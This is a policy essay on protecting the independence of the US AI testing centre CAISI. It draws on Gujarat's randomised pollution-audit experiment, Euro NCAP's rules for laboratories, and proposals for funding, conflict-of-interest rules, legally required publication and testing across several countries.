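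The administration has a reasonable security argument. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA has far more experience with cyberattacks than a small civilian office. A White House official also said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Others told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to evaluating cyber capabilities or protecting federal systems.

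Critics object to how much the government keeps secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions in public. Budd's more practical objection was that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security weaknesses.

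The security argument doesn't justify hiding how often a chatbot invents facts. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had also yet to release the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials are following it.

Another event may have made developers warier of government testing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a security concern that it later described as a narrow way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department fully lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days beforehand but had little influence on the decision. Even so, a developer might now hesitate to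 show CAISI a weakness, because its parent department can take a product off the market. A rating body should therefore have no part in such decisions, and the law should limit when other officials can use its confidential findings to restrict a product. The body would still need to pass on evidence of immediate danger.

### Rating foreign products and promoting domestic ones

The Commerce Department promotes American business, which makes it an awkward parent agency for a product tester. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the AI Safety Institute with CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He said the centre would "evaluate and enhance US innovation", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.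 An office with both tasks has an interest in American products scoring well.

The conflict was visible when CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation that September. MeriTalk quotes Secretary Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Most people probably heard only his version. CAISI itself wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task", and warned that its measurements had known limitations.

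There is no sign that Lutnick changed any scores, and the security gap CAISI measured was very large. Bias is more likely to enter earlier, when the tester chooses which products to compare and which questions to ask. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese narratives as the American models did. This is fair to measure, but a balanced test would also cover subjects on which American developers or officials might prefer a slanted answer. The four American models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk points out that the comparison left out Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's AI company and had been found to produce misinformation and hateful language.

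Moving the centre to another department would not necessarily help. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State. Each has its own interests, and the War Department would also buy the products. Congress is not neutral either. Budd praised CAISI for highlighting how Chinese models compare with American ones, and Khanna wanted more tests for Chinese propaganda. If the centre found that a Chinese model was the best buy for most offices, it might have few defenders in either party.

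A scheme can limit this bias by applying its ordinary rules to every product, regardless of its country of origin, as NHTSA does with Toyotas and Fords. The tester should write and publish its own summary. Ministers should see the results no earlier than the developers do, and should comment separately, so that readers can distinguish the test findings from political comment.

### Auditors who depended on their clients

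The best evidence on who should pay a tester comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The plants choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the readings properly, which suggests that they made some readings up.

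They ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, half of which continued under the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
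- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut the rate by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

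Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change relative to the usual spread of readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants responded because the regulator would now receive reliable reports and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Designers of a rating scheme should therefore be wary of copying only the cheapest part. Making the tests public might also change the result, since other people can then repeat them on a chatbot, whereas few can check a factory's chimney.

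### Carmakers that pay for their own tests

Under Euro NCAP's 2026 rules, when a carmaker pays for a test of its own car, Euro NCAP normally accepts the carmaker's choice of laboratory but has the final say. After a laboratory has tested the same make three times in a row, the carmaker must propose a different one for Euro NCAP to approve.

The rotation rule applies to each brand separately, so a company with four brands could send 12 cars in a row to its favourite laboratory, three from each brand. Gujarat's old system similarly barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Under rotation, the client still chooses the replacement, so a laboratory that wants future business has a reason to please the client.

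Euro NCAP has other protections that Gujarat's old system lacked in practice. It sets the test procedure, publishes the result itself and controls how the laboratory gets the cars. Which variant of a car is tested does not depend on who pays. If a laboratory makes a mistake that could affect the rating, it must repeat the test at its own expense. These rules make it much harder for a laboratory that favours the carmaker to improve a score, though they do not remove the incentive to do so.

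An AI scheme could charge every developer a fee, perhaps based on sales, and pay laboratories from a common fund. It would assign products to laboratories at random and have a second laboratory recheck a fifth of the products. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, which also published Huang's proposal for a government testbed, proposes a clearinghouse that would assign AI auditors neutrally.

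Rechecks have to take chance into account. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 products and a second one rechecks eight of them, each using its own set of 285 tasks. For a product that solves half the tasks, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. To have an 80% chance of showing up in a single recheck, the first laboratory's bias would have to be about

2.8 × 4.2 ≈ 12 points.

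Averaging all eight gaps reduces that to

2.8 × 4.2 ÷ √8 ≈ 4 points.

The people running the scheme should judge a laboratory on its whole record before accusing it of anything. This approach would miss a laboratory that added 10 points to only one favoured client's score, unless the rechecks happened to include that client and the gap was noticeable.

A developer that pays must also lose the right to withdraw once testing begins. Otherwise it could see a bad score and cancel before publication.

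### Goodwill, credits and former colleagues

A government that pays for all its own tests can still depend on the companies it rates. American developers choose whether to give CAISI access to their models, and CAISI needs their help to test models with the filters off. OpenAI has lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power and has publicly called for more resources for it. This support may be sincere, since a skilled civilian tester is useful to developers too. But a tester with a precarious budget might hesitate to embarrass one of its main supporters.

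Nobody has shown that this softened any of CAISI's findings. Softening would be hard to detect, because it could be a delayed report, a gentler summary or a skipped test. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found. So a tester with voluntary access can report faults, at least to the developer, although the developer decides what those documents include.

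Free credits, which let a tester use a model without paying, create a more ordinary temptation. Suppose a full test involves 285 tasks with five attempts at each, every attempt uses a million tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. These are invented prices, but they give a sense of scale:

285 × 5 × $10 = $14,250 per product.

Testing 40 products four times a year would cost about $2.3 million, or about $23 million with a budget of ten million tokens per attempt. Credits could unintentionally bias the scores if testers gave larger token budgets to models they could use for free than to models they had to pay for.

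CAISI would struggle to pay such bills. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says AISI has almost six times as much. By either account, the United States, home to the leading developers, spends far less than Britain on testing them. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

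Expertise is even harder to get from neutral sources. Much of the knowledge needed to test frontier models is inside the companies that build them. In July 2026, for example, CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Former employees may still have friends or shares at their old company, or hope to return. But if a government refused to hire any of them as testers, it would lose people who know how developers tune models and where tests go wrong. Burns's removal shows that a past job can also give politicians an excuse to remove a qualified director, whatever the director's conduct.

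Narrower rules would probably work better. Staff could sell their shares in rated companies and stay out of tests of a former employer for two years. They could also agree not to join a rated company for a year after leaving, though a long ban would put off good applicants. The tester can give two teams the same answers to mark without saying which product generated them. These rules should apply to contractors too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test from Scale AI, which has already run it on about 30 frontier models. A company in that position should disclose which of those models' developers are its customers.

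A tester can publish the terms it offers developers for access and make them the same for all. It should base public scores on ordinary accounts and downloaded weights as far as possible, and report "access refused" where a developer declines a test with filters off. A developer can still refuse, but the tester then has less reason to keep quiet in exchange for its cooperation.

### Which protections would have helped

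The United States had no law protecting CAISI's independence when Transformer reviewed the proposals in mid-July. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which had reached a House committee, would write the centre's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private bodies to audit models. The five senators were still calling for a statutory framework in August. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

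The measure in force is Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Its benchmarks are classified, so they don't contribute to a public ranking, and a president can revoke the order at any time.

**A legal duty to publish** would address the June halt most directly. CAISI would be harder to abolish if its role were written into law, but officials could still tell it to keep its reports private. The law would have to require publication within, say, 30 days of the developers' deadline for comments. It could also give legal force to the scheme's list of results that the tester may withhold. An inspector or court would need the power to see what officials had withheld, in case they interpreted "national security" too broadly.

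**A fixed term** would have helped Burns if the law allowed removal only for misconduct or inability to do the job, though American presidents have challenged limits on their power to remove officials. It would not have stopped Fall from resigning, and it does not ensure that reports are published while the post is empty. For that, the law could allow career staff to publish finished reports without a director's signature.

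**Separate funding** matters because a government can weaken a tester by cutting its budget. A fee on developers or a budget fixed for five years would be harder to cut after a bad test result. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre with some of the flexibility of a private organisation and a long-term partnership with the Commerce Department. This might help it hire experts. But the laboratory would also support export promotion, so the conflict that Lutnick's statement exposed would remain.

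**Outside replication** gave Weeks a way to back down in 1953, but inconclusive replications can be misused. Before the Academy's review, a Senate committee had pushed for a separate test of AD-X2 by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ritchie promoted the inconclusive results as favourable. A scheme should therefore require anyone repeating its work to publish a plan and use enough tasks to settle the dispute. Replicators also need access to the tasks and transcripts, which is very difficult when the benchmarks are classified.

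Testing by several countries offers the best protection against one government stopping publication. AISI continued to publish comparisons in 2026 while CAISI's future was in doubt, and each partner in a joint report can publish its own share of the results. But AISI has political ties too, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Several governments could also share a bias, for example against Chinese products.

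Combining results from several countries makes it harder for one country to favour its own developer. Suppose laboratories in three countries test the same snapshot and score it at 79, 80 and, in the developer's home country, 90. The average is 83, but the median is 80, so the home country's score has little effect if the median is used. All three laboratories would have to use the same secret tasks or carefully matched ones, and each extra laboratory that holds the tasks adds to the risk of a leak.
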